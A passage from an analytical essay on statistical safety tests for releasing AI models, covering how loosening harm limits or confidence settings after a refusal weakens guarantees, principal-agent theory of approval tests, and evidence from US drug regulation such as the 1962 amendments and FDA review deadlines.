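The strict policies also can't run forever, because a fixed δ eventually runs out. The researchers therefore limited the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 rounds instead of over the model's whole lifetime. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

A Seldonian pipeline faces the same risk if g measures harm relative to the current model and allows some increase each time. A fixed limit on absolute harm prevents unlimited decline, but a model that starts well below the limit can still drift up to it.

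### Settings that turn a refusal into a pass

The third option is to keep the same model and change the test. *Solver could not find a feasible solution*, a help page for optimisation software, suggests that a user who required a constraint to hold 95% of the time could lower this to 90% and try again. This makes sense for someone planning deliveries, who has learned that the original target was too ambitious. But in a safety test, the refusal may have been a correct warning, and the release will include a claim about how often such warnings fail.

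A developer can loosen five settings without touching the model:

- the harm limit, τ;
- δ, the accepted false approval rate;
- the harm measure, such as what counts as a harmful response;
- the type of bound, such as the t-test or Hoeffding's inequality;
- the test population, meaning the prompts or users that the safety data represent.

Small changes are often enough to reverse a refusal. Suppose 87 of the chatbot's 1,000 test responses are harmful. The t-test's upper bound on the harmful rate is 10.17%, just over the 10% limit, so the pipeline refuses to deploy the chatbot. Each change below reverses that decision by itself.

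| Change | Upper confidence bound | Harm limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.17% | 10% | Refusal |
| Raise the harm limit by half a point | 10.17% | 10.5% | Release |
| Raise δ from 5% to 10% | 9.84% | 10% | Release |
| Reclassify two of the 87 responses as harmless | 9.95% | 10% | Release |
| Drop 20 prompts as unrealistic, five of which had drawn harmful responses | 9.82% | 10% | Release |

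Changing the bound wouldn't help here, because the t-test is already more lenient than Hoeffding's inequality. In the earlier example with 80 harmful responses, though, switching to the t-test would change the decision from refusal to release.

Some of these changes are hard to notice. Chittepu and colleagues use a learned model to score harm, so retraining that model changes the harm measure even if the written rule stays the same.

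### What a later change does to the guarantee

The original guarantee covers a procedure fixed before anyone has seen the safety data. If the developer would have loosened the test after a refusal, the procedure included that looser test from the start.

In the chatbot example, a model just over the 10% limit passes the original test about 6% of the time. If the developer raises the limit to 10.5% whenever that would let a failed model pass, the pass rate rises to about 16%. If the developer is also willing to raise δ to 10%, it rises to about 25%. Every release could still come with a document describing a 10% limit and a δ of 5%, because the developer changes the settings only when a model fails.

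The settings affect the guarantee in different ways. The upper confidence bound doesn't depend on the harm limit, so a bound of 10.17% is still valid after someone changes the limit. The developer can truthfully report 95% confidence that the harm rate is no higher than 10.17%, but the promise about models with harm rates over 10% no longer holds. If the developer always raises the limit to meet the result, the pipeline will release every model, even though each bound is valid.

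Changing the harm measure, the bound or the test population is worse, because even the new statement may be unreliable. A developer who tries several versions and reports the one that passes is selecting a lucky result. The chances of error add up across the versions, as they do in the search over models that Thomas and colleagues warn about. With four versions, each tested at a δ of 5%, the chance that the chosen bound is wrong could be as high as 20%. Listing the four versions in advance and testing each at a δ of 1.25% would keep that chance within 5%.

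A developer can use a more efficient test from the start without weakening the guarantee. *CSPI-MT* (2024) presents tests that keep the error rate close to its target and detect more real improvements than existing methods, especially when safety requirements are strict and the data are noisy. The researchers tried them on synthetic data and on records from French job-search counselling. A developer who chooses such a test before collecting the safety data gets fewer false refusals, but switching to it after a refusal has to be counted as another attempt.

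### When a revision is justified

It should be possible to revise the rule, because the first version of a harm limit is often partly a guess, and some constraints are impossible to meet however much data the developer collects. One such constraint, in the insulin simulation, led to 32 refusals out of 32.

A revised limit is easiest to defend when it follows from new information about harm or benefit. Suppose the developer set the chatbot's limit at 10% believing that the fallback gave harmful responses 5% of the time, and an audit then finds that the true rate is 15%. Refusing the candidate now does much more harm than it seemed to, because it keeps the fallback in use, and a limit of 12% might be reasonable. The developer would have had the same reason to change the limit if the candidate had passed. In the earlier example, the only reason to raise the limit to 10.5% is that the bound came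 out at 10.17%.

Corrections to the data need similar care. The labellers may have misclassified two harmless responses, but if someone rechecks only the 87 responses marked harmful, the count can fall but not rise. The other 913 probably contain mistakes too, so a fair review would cover all 1,000, or a random sample of them, with reviewers who don't know the original labels.

The revised test should use fresh data. With the old data, the developer already knows roughly how the candidate will score and can choose a limit the candidate will pass. Fresh data make the new test valid for the new limit, but that test is still a second attempt. If both tests use a δ of 5%, the chance that at least one approves a model it should have refused can be almost 10%.

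Before running the new test, the developer should also record the old setting, the new one, the reason for the change and the date. A record can't prove that the reason is honest, but it lets outsiders count the attempts and look for a pattern. New information should sometimes show that a product is more dangerous than people thought, so if a developer revises a rule six times and loosens it every time, pressure to release is a more likely explanation than new evidence. The same check applies to AI companies that revise their own safety policies, which a later section covers.

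## How a strict test changes what developers submit

When one party makes a product and another approves it, the test affects which products are submitted. The calculations so far have left this out. If half the candidates were unsafe under a lenient test, half were still unsafe under a strict one. But a developer who has to pay for the evidence will first consider whether it is worth buying. Under a strict test, developers will more often decide that it isn't, both for bad products and for some good ones.

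Economists have studied this problem mainly with drug companies and the FDA in mind. In most of their models, the developer knows more about its product than the approver does, pays for a trial, and earns money only if the approver accepts the result. A bad product is one the approver would turn down if it knew the truth.

### When a bad product is worth submitting

A developer who knows its product is bad can still hope for a lucky trial. If the product passes with probability δ, the trial is worth paying for only when

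δ × revenue > cost of the trial.

If a trial costs $50 million and approval brings in $1 billion, the expected revenue equals the cost when δ is 5%. Below that, the trial loses money on average, so a developer who cares only about expected profit won't run it. The approver then makes no false approvals, even though its test would pass some bad products if anyone submitted them.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) used this argument to explain why anyone would choose a test that limits one kind of error before considering the other. Weighing the two errors against each other rarely leads to the usual thresholds. If larger mistakes count for more, a 5% test is the best choice only for someone who thinks false approvals are about 102 times as bad as false refusals. Someone who thinks they are three times as bad would use a test of about 34%. Deterrence is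 a better reason to be strict, because bad ideas are much easier to come up with than good ones, and people will submit them if doing so is profitable. For an approver who expects nearly all potential proposals to be bad, the best δ is close to the cost of the trial divided by the revenue.

Higher revenue from approval can lead developers to submit more bad products. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of bad drugs and 80% of good ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a bad drug won't run the trial, because it would lose $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. With 20 bad drugs in trials for every good one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be bad. Cutting the pass rate for bad drugs to 0.5% would make their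 trials unprofitable again.

Bates and colleagues also took three simplified versions of the FDA's rules and worked out what a company could expect to gain under each by testing a drug it knew to be useless. They assumed the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Rule | Chance that a useless drug passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
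|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

These numbers are a problem for the 27.9% false approval rate proposed for pancreatic cancer drugs, which was based on the assumption that half of the drugs tested would work. At that rate, a company could profit from a $50 million trial of a useless drug if approval was worth more than about $179 million. If this drew in enough useless drugs to make up 80% of those tested, more than half of the approved drugs would be useless, compared with the 22% originally calculated. Bates and colleagues also criticize the published version of the study that proposed this rate for treating the supply of drugs as fixed.

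However, in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) calculated that a δ of about 15% would be strict enough for an average late-stage drug trial. Bates and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion because they looked at unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. They also left out several things that discourage companies from gambling, including lawsuits, reputational damage and insurers who won't pay much for a drug with weak evidence.

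The revenue in the inequality is what a bad product would earn after approval, which may be much less than a good one would earn. If customers would abandon a bad product after it had earned $200 million, any δ below 25% would deter its developer from running a $50 million trial. An approver who watches products closely after release can therefore use a more lenient test.

### Good products that nobody submits

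A developer with a good product does the same calculation with a better chance of passing. It runs the trial only if

power × revenue > cost of the trial.

If a good product would earn $60 million after passing and has an 80% chance of passing, its expected revenue is $48 million. That is less than the cost of a $50 million trial, so the developer doesn't submit it. Making the test stricter without enlarging the trial lowers its power, which is the chance that a good product passes, so a good product must earn more to justify the trial. The table assumes a $50 million trial of fixed size that has 80% power when δ is 5%.

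| δ | Developers submit bad products worth more than | Power | Developers submit good products worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $333 million | 93% | $54 million |
| 5% | $1 billion | 80% | $62.5 million |
| 1% | $5 billion | 56% | $89 million |
| 0.1% | $50 billion | 27% | $183 million |

Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% deters bad products worth between $1 billion and $50 billion, but also good ones worth between $62.5 million and $183 million. That may be a good trade if there are many potential blockbusters, but the approver can't easily check whether it is. Suppose there are 100 good products, 40 of them worth $60 million each and the rest worth much more. At a δ of 5%, developers submit 60 and the test passes 48. Even a perfect audit of the approver's records would find only 12 false refusals, although 52 of the 100 good products never reached users. As Tetenov points out, the approver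 can't see the bad products it deters either, so it doesn't know how much good its strictness does.

Whether society loses anything when a developer stays out depends on what the product is worth to users, who often gain more than they pay. If revenue reflected the product's whole value, spending $50 million on an 80% chance of $60 million would be a poor use of society's money too. But a treatment for a rare disease might earn $60 million and do $500 million worth of good. The developer would still not run a $50 million trial with an 80% chance of success, even though its expected benefits would be $400 million.

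### Developers who choose the size of the trial

A real developer can also decide how much evidence to collect. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) adds this choice to the model. Each patient in a trial either improves or doesn't, and a drug is good if it helps at least as large a share of patients as the current treatment. The developer pays a fixed cost plus a cost for each patient.

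A developer with a bad drug chooses the smallest trial allowed, because more data would only make the drug's failure clearer. If the drug is better, the developer adds patients until another one would cost more than the improved chance of approval is worth.

For any δ, developers run a trial only if their drug's quality is above a participation threshold. Raising δ lowers this threshold. At the δ that Hossain and colleagues call the critical p-value, the threshold equals the quality of the current treatment, so all the good drugs enter and all the bad ones stay out. On either side of that point, no kind of error switches between rising and falling as δ increases.

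| | False approvals | Good drugs that nobody submits | All good drugs that miss approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ below the critical value | None | Fall as δ rises | Fall as δ rises |
| δ above the critical value | Rise as δ rises | None | Fall as δ rises |

An approver should therefore never set δ below the critical value. Raising it to that point lets through more good drugs and no bad ones. Above that point there is a tradeoff, and the best choice depends on how bad each error is.

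A drug that is exactly as good as the current treatment passes with probability δ however large the trial is, so its developer runs the smallest trial. The critical value is therefore the cost of that trial divided by the revenue, which is Tetenov's ratio again.

An approver that relies on its own records could still choose the wrong test. Imagine that 50 excellent drugs pass a strict test 95% of the time, while the developers of 50 slightly better-than-average drugs don't submit them. Under a looser test, the excellent drugs pass 97% of the time, and the other 50 are submitted and pass 60% of the time. The share of good drugs that fail after being submitted rises from 5% to 21.5%, which makes the looser test look worse, but the number of good drugs that reach patients rises from about 47 to about 78. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where most of the good drugs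 were only slightly better than the current treatment.

Hossain and colleagues then compared the model with public data on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. For a drug with about the median revenue in its class, the critical value was close to the conventional 5%. For a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue, it was between 10% and 20%, which suggests that a 5% test needlessly discourages less profitable cancer drugs. A looser test would also lead developers to submit bad drugs with higher potential revenue, but the researchers think a useless drug would rarely earn that much, because doctors and regulators would find out that it didn't work.

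The match with 5% is weak evidence for the model. Costs and revenues vary widely within each class, and the fixed costs include research that a company has already paid for before it decides whether to run a trial. For cancer drugs, the median fixed cost was about $650 million, which gives a critical value of 5% at a revenue of about $13 billion. A company with an abandoned drug might face only the $50 million cost of a trial, which would lower the critical value to about 0.4%.

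### Developers who are unsure or cautious

Developers seldom know for certain whether their product is good. With the same $50 million trial, a δ of 5%, 80% power and revenue of $500 million, a developer who knew the product was bad would stay out. But a developer who thought it had a 7% chance of being good would roughly break even, because the product would have about a 10% chance of passing. If every applicant were in that position, about 47% of the approved products would be bad.

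So a test that deters developers who know their product is bad can still attract developers who only suspect it. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) calculated the largest share of approved products that could be bad in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*. Their formula works because developers pay for a trial only if they are confident enough in their product, and they need more confidence when the trial costs more relative to the revenue. If the product in the last example were worth only $100 million, developers would enter only if they thought it was at least 60% likely to be good, and at most 4% of approved products would be bad.

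Shi and colleagues conclude that δ usually has to be lower than Tetenov's ratio when developers are unsure. Tetenov had found that, under certain assumptions, that ratio was still strict enough. They disagree because Shi and colleagues treat every bad approval as equally harmful, while Tetenov's approver gains or loses more when a product is much better or much worse than the alternative. The stricter rule seems more suitable when even a product that barely breaks the limit is unacceptable.

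Caution makes a developer less willing to run a trial. Suppose a company has $60 million and would have to spend $50 million on a trial that a good product has an 80% chance of passing. If the company cared only about expected profit, it would run the trial for a good product when approval would bring in more than $62.5 million. If it valued every doubling of its wealth equally, a common way to model caution, it would need about $84 million. No realistic revenue would persuade this cautious company to test a product it knew was bad, because it would have a 95% chance of losing most of its money.

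Risk aversion therefore deters bad products far more than good ones, so an approver dealing with cautious developers can use a looser test. In one drug example, Shi and colleagues assumed a $200 million trial, a δ of 0.5% and $25 billion in revenue for a drug that works. At most 39% of approved drugs would be useless if companies were indifferent to risk, and at most 23% if they were highly cautious. This difference almost disappears for drugs worth $1 billion.

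An approver who overlooks developers' caution may set a test that nobody will take. This can happen even when developers are indifferent to risk. In one of the paper's simulations, a trial costs 10 and approval is worth 25. If δ is below about 10%, even a developer who is certain its product is good won't apply. An approver using the conventional 5% would make no false approvals, but only because it would have no applicants.

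### Evidence that limits what a developer can earn

Tetenov's rule requires the approver to know how much a product would earn, which the developer has every reason to understate. Bates and colleagues get around this with e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if the product is bad. The approver lets a developer who spent C on a trial earn at most

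C × e-value.

A developer with a bad product can then expect to earn at most C, so it can't profit on average. Bates and colleagues prove that every contract with this property has the same form.

The chatbot with a harm limit of 10% is a convenient example. One way to build an e-value is to start at 1 and multiply by a factor for each test response. The factor is the probability of the result if the true harm rate were 5%, divided by its probability if the rate were 10%. A harmful response multiplies the e-value by 0.5, and a harmless one multiplies it by about 1.056. For a model exactly at the limit, the average factor is

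0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.056 ≈ 1,

and for a worse model it is below 1. If 5 of 100 responses are harmful, the e-value is about 5.3. If 10 of 200 are harmful, it is about 28. After a $50 million trial, these would allow earnings of up to about $266 million and $1.4 billion. Because e-values grow so quickly with more data, the limit rarely holds back a good product for long.

The developer chooses which e-value to use before it sees any data. If it knows how good its product is and how much revenue it could bring in, its best choice is an ordinary pass-or-fail test with δ equal to the cost divided by the revenue. The approver gets Tetenov's rule without having to know the revenue. The developer picks a 20% test if revenue is 5 times the cost and a 2% test if revenue is 50 times the cost. The 20% test lets through more good products than a 5% test would.

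E-values also help with the retesting problem from the last section, where a developer keeps adding data until the model passes. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is still a valid e-value whenever the developer stops, even if the good results are the reason for stopping. The chatbot calculation above is an e-process. If the model is unsafe, the chance that the running value *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a pipeline could check the value after every response and release the model as soon as it does.

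The developer does, however, have to guess its model's rate of harmful responses reasonably well. The factors above suit a model that is harmful about 5% of the time. If the true rate is 8%, the evidence tends to shrink as data arrive, even though the model is safe. With factors designed for 8%, the evidence would reach 20 after roughly 1,300 responses on average, close to the about 1,140 that an ordinary test needs for 80% power.

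Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extended the theory to developers who can stop testing whenever they like. They proved that a contract makes every bad product unprofitable under every stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. An approver who wants that protection therefore has to use an e-process, whether or not they call it that.

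Their result also covers payments made along the way, which the approver can't take back if later evidence is worse. The probability that a bad product's evidence ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*, so promising a payment at that level costs at most the payment divided by *a*. For an entry cost of $50 million, the approver could allow earnings of $80 million when the evidence reaches 2, $20 million more at 4 and $40 million more at 8, because

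80/2 + 20/4 + 40/8 = 50.

The approver could instead allow $10 million, $20 million and $320 million at the same levels. This second schedule allows a good product more in total but makes the developer wait for most of it. The guarantee protects only the approver. A developer who is impatient enough may find no such schedule worth entering, even with a good product.

Chugg and colleagues assume that the developer pays once at the start and nothing for later rounds. Bates and colleagues include a cost for each round but have to fix the maximum number of rounds in advance. A bigger practical problem is that someone has to enforce the limit on earnings, and the FDA doesn't cap what a company earns from an approved drug. An AI developer could limit the number of users instead, as a later section discusses.

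### Who should decide when to stop

An approver can also influence a developer by controlling how long the research goes on. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) compares three arrangements. In the first, the developer decides when to stop and makes a single request that the approver must accept or reject. In the second, the approver can keep asking for more evidence. In the third, the approver commits to a standard before the research starts. The paper compares these arrangements to US drug regulation in its early years, after 1938 and after 1962.

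Both sides start with the same beliefs and see all the results, unlike in Tetenov's model. They still disagree about how much research to do, because the developer pays for it and wants approval whether or not the product is good.

Letting developers decide when to stop testing works badly when research is free and instant. Suppose that half of all products are good and a false approval does 10 times as much harm as a correct approval does good. Under the break-even rule, the approver accepts any product that is at least 90.9% likely to be good. A developer will keep testing until its results reach that level or show that the product is clearly bad. Out of 100 products, the approver will accept all 50 good ones and 5 of the 50 bad ones, and the harm from those 5 will cancel out the entire benefit. If the approver set the standard in advance, it could demand near certainty and avoid both approving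 bad products and rejecting good ones.

When research is expensive, an approver who doesn't pay for it asks for too much evidence, and the developer, expecting this, gives up too early on products that might have turned out well. Giving the developer control reduces both problems, so Henry and Ottaviani find that doing so is better for society when research is expensive enough or delay does enough harm.

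Their argument for developer control counts the developer's profit as part of the benefit to society and assumes that the approver's losses include all the harm from a bad product. The argument is much weaker if strangers bear much of the harm, as they may with a dangerous AI model.

The more useful comparison in practice is between an approver who can always ask for more evidence and one who commits to a bar in advance. The first sets a higher bar and so discourages more research. Committing to a somewhat lower bar leaves both the approver and the developer better off. This supports telling developers before they start exactly what evidence would be enough.

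### Applying the theory to AI models

All these theoretical models apply only if the approver can reject a product and has a reason to do so. An AI company often writes the safety test, runs it and decides what the result means. The revenue from approval then goes to the party that grants it, and δ deters nobody. The theory might still apply inside a company, between a team that wants to release an AI model and a safety team whose decision management can't overrule. But a developer that runs its own tests can also do so in private and report only the successes, while Henry and Ottaviani assume that everyone sees the results.

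Another difference is the cost of trying again. In the drug example, a developer who expects to profit from a first attempt will also want to make a second if the first fails, since the money already spent is gone either way. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, approval takes 20 attempts on average. At $50 million per trial, the developer could expect to spend $1 billion getting a bad product approved and, with $2 billion in revenue, still make $1 billion. A test that doesn't deter the first attempt may therefore not stop the product at all.

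For an AI model, another attempt might mean some extra training and a rerun of the same test. If that costs $100,000 and approval is worth $1 billion, Tetenov's ratio is 0.01%. At a δ of 5%, a developer whose candidates were all barely over the harm limit could expect to spend about $2 million to get one approved. For the same power, the sample-size formula gives only about 3.4 times as much data for a δ of 0.01% as for 5%, so a much stricter test could be affordable.

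The approver could also make further attempts more expensive, or correct for the number of attempts by tightening each test. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that this correction is necessary if testing more hypotheses costs a developer nothing extra. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, it deters developers enough that no correction is needed. AI safety tests are probably closer to the first case, because most of the expense is in building the test.

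Cheap tests have the advantage of keeping out fewer good products. A safe model with an 80% chance of passing a $100,000 test needs only $125,000 in revenue to make the test worthwhile. This advantage shrinks when the harm limit is very low. A limit of 1 in a million requires checking 3 million responses. If people had to check them all at $1 each, the test would cost $3 million, and a small developer with a safe model might well stay out.

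The theory also relies on bad products earning no more than good ones. This assumption is reasonable for drugs, because patients and doctors have little reason to keep buying a drug that doesn't work. But an unsafe AI model may work very well for its users while harming other people. It might even earn more than a safe one if making a model safe reduces its performance. Customers would then do little to discourage the developer, so any deterrent would have to come from liability or the test itself.

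Where no law requires a safety test, an AI developer that finds the test too expensive can skip it and release the model anyway, whereas a drug company that decides against a trial can't sell the drug. Making a voluntary test stricter could therefore increase the number of untested models in use.

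## Evidence from drug approval

In theory, a stricter test leads developers to hold back some good products as well as bad ones, but the theory doesn't predict how many. It can be checked against the long record of drug regulation in the United States, where companies have needed approval to sell new drugs since 1938 and Congress made the test much stricter in 1962.

### The 1962 amendments

Under the 1938 law, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency didn't reject it within 60 days. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which followed the discovery that the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, also required evidence that the drug worked. They ended automatic approval and made companies submit animal results and a research plan before testing a drug on people.

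Companies introduced far fewer new drugs after the 1962 law. The economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In a 1973 study, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from demand, including the number of prescriptions. The model predicted many more new drugs after 1962 than companies introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law.

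Ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. If so, at least 22 of the 26 drugs lost each year would have worked. These ratings were expert opinions, though, and a drug can work without being better than the ones already on sale.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected to Peltzman's estimate of what would have happened without the 1962 law. His model includes only demand, so it attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed around that time. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Better toxicology gave companies reasons to run more tests even where no law required them. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies, and Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee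 that this would have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

Another economist, Martin Baily, had tried to separate the law's effect from that of running out of easy discoveries. His equation implied that the law multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, his measure of how far easy discoveries had run out lost almost all its effect, so it was probably a poor measure.

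They used Britain as a comparison instead. British companies had access to the same science and went through the same thalidomide scandal, but Britain didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1971. The table gives the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per million dollars of research, in 1963 prices.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
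| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and nearly threefold in Britain. After 1971, Britain had the larger decline, with productivity falling by more than half, compared with about a quarter in the United States.

Grabowski and colleagues then assumed that regulation caused none of the decline in British productivity before 1971, about 15% a year, and that American productivity would have declined at the same rate without the 1962 law. On those assumptions, the law multiplied the average research cost of a new American drug by 2.3. They also measured strictness by how long the FDA took to approve a drug, which rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, and got a factor of 1.86.

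These estimates are deliberately low, since regulation probably caused some of Britain's decline too. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet the American standard. The main weakness is that the British data include only two years before the law, so the comparison would be distorted if those years were unusual. Still, this is better evidence than Peltzman's model. It suggests that the law explains roughly half of the sixfold fall in proportional terms (2.3 × 2.6 ≈ 6) and that much of the decline would have happened anyway.

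The law also seems to have affected who developed drugs and where they sold them. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could spread the cost of trials over more products and countries. After 1962, companies also launched a growing share of American discoveries in Britain before, or instead of, launching them in the United States.

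*Peltzman Revisited*, a recent working paper, studies the effects of easier FDA approval. More companies entered the market for generic drugs after a 2017 law, and prices fell. The paper estimates that this discouraged some innovation but that the benefit to consumers was larger. It also finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. The vaccines are an extreme case, because each month of delay during a pandemic did far more harm than it would for most drugs.

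### Approval as a source of demand

A strict test can also make a product easier to sell. People who can't tell good drugs from bad ones may avoid new drugs altogether, and approval from a regulator they trust gives them a reason to try them. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) presents a mathematical model of this argument, as does an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009).

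In the model, a firm has one product of uncertain quality and can run up to two experiments before asking for approval. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm does and can refuse the product. Suppose the evidence so far is equivalent to 4 successes in 10 trials, an expected quality of 40%. Without a regulator, the firm would start selling. If the regulator requires 41%, the firm has to run an experiment first. A success raises the estimate to 5 in 11, or 45%, and the regulator approves the product. A failure lowers it to 4 in 11, or 36%, and the firm then needs a success in its second experiment to reach 5 in 12, just under 42%, and get approval.

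Even a small disagreement over standards therefore produces evidence that the firm wouldn't otherwise have paid for. Users know more about the approved products, so they are more likely to try one and to switch when another is better. According to Carpenter and colleagues, this can happen even if approval hardly improves the products' average quality and users don't mind risk. Cost-benefit studies that include only the improvement in safety would leave out this effect.

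The model predicts that people will use approved products more. It includes only one firm, so it can't show that more firms will enter the market. But higher demand would give them a reason to enter. In the earlier example, a good product that would earn $60 million wasn't worth a $50 million trial with an 80% chance of success. If confidence in approved products raised that revenue to $70 million, the expected revenue would be $56 million and the developer would run the trial.

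Confidence also makes bad products more valuable. The same one-sixth increase would raise a bad product's revenue from $900 million to $1.05 billion, and at a δ of 5% its developer could then expect to profit from a trial. So a trusted approver attracts more gambling on bad products and may need a stricter test to remain trustworthy.

The sales figures that Grabowski and colleagues collected allow a rough check of the confidence argument. New drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 had average sales of about $1.7 million a year in their first three years, compared with $3.2 million for those introduced between 1967 and 1971. But the whole market more than doubled, so the average new drug's share of all sales fell from about 0.09% to 0.07%. Confidence might have helped the whole market to grow, so these figures don't refute the argument, but they give no sign that the 1962 law made new drugs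 more attractive than old ones.

### Faster reviews

By the 1980s, patients and companies were complaining more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused. In 1992, Congress allowed the agency to charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers, so reviews could become faster without becoming less thorough. It now aims to decide within six months on drugs that get priority review and within ten months on most others.

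Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated whether the faster reviews were worth it. In a 2005 draft, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, they calculated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of about 56,000 life-years at most. Philipson and Sun valued the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the harm to safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

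This upper limit on harm may be too low, because it relies on reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA, and many harmful reactions go unreported. For Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks, the reports implied about 1,350 deaths. Graham and colleagues (2005) instead compared the medical records of patients in a Californian health plan and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide, about 44% of them fatal. An FDA official disputed this estimate. If the estimate is right and each person who died lost about 16 years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of at least 630,000 life-years, twice the highest estimate of the gain from faster reviews.

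However, the fees caused all of that harm only if a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. If a slower review would have only delayed approval by six months, then faster review caused roughly a tenth of the harm, or 63,000 to 100,000 life-years, because Vioxx was on sale for about five years. That is well below the estimated gain. The case for faster reviews depends on whether more time would have revealed the danger, which nobody can now test.

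### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline could do harm even if faster reviews are good on average. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many drugs in each group later had a serious safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market or the FDA gave it a "black box" warning, its most severe kind. They initially reported rates of 14% for drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3% for the others.

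The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these figures. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the agency's records had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 with serious problems) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11). If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%.

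The dispute seems to have been partly about which drugs belonged in which group. In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official says the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, but in the corrected data only 28% were.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period with more measures of harm and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their data on advisory committees suggested that this may be because reviewers short of time skimp on the last stages of a review, such as deciding what warnings the label needs. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both,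 they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and these problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had a reputation to defend, and the dispute remains unresolved.

Evidence from other countries makes the general idea more plausible. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, compared with 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. No official target explains this surge, and the researchers think regulators want to finish pending work before the new year. The surge was larger in years when a regulator had approved few drugs by the end of November.

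Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of harm, including hospitalisations and deaths. The researchers accounted for the disease, the size of the market and whether the drug had priority review. They also found no sign that companies timed their applications to get a December decision. But popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, and the researchers could adjust for this directly only in the American data.

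Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they don't conclude that the rushed approvals did more harm than good, because they couldn't measure how much the drugs helped. If the usual standard is too strict, approving more drugs in December might save lives on balance. Even so, it would make little sense to loosen the standard only for drugs that happen to be under review at the end of the year.

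### The bias towards short trials

The length of a trial can also influence which drugs companies try to develop. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), using cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011. A company usually has to show that its cancer drug helps patients live longer, so a trial takes longer when patients already have a good chance of surviving for years.

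"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" compares two prostate cancer trials. One followed patients whose cancer had already spread for a median of about 13 months. It took three years in total, and a private company funded it. The other followed patients with early-stage cancer for a median of nine years. It took 18 years in total, and the US government's National Cancer Institute funded it. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies often file before trials begin. A company that files on the day its trial starts has 17 years of protection left after a three-year trial and two years after an 18-year trial.

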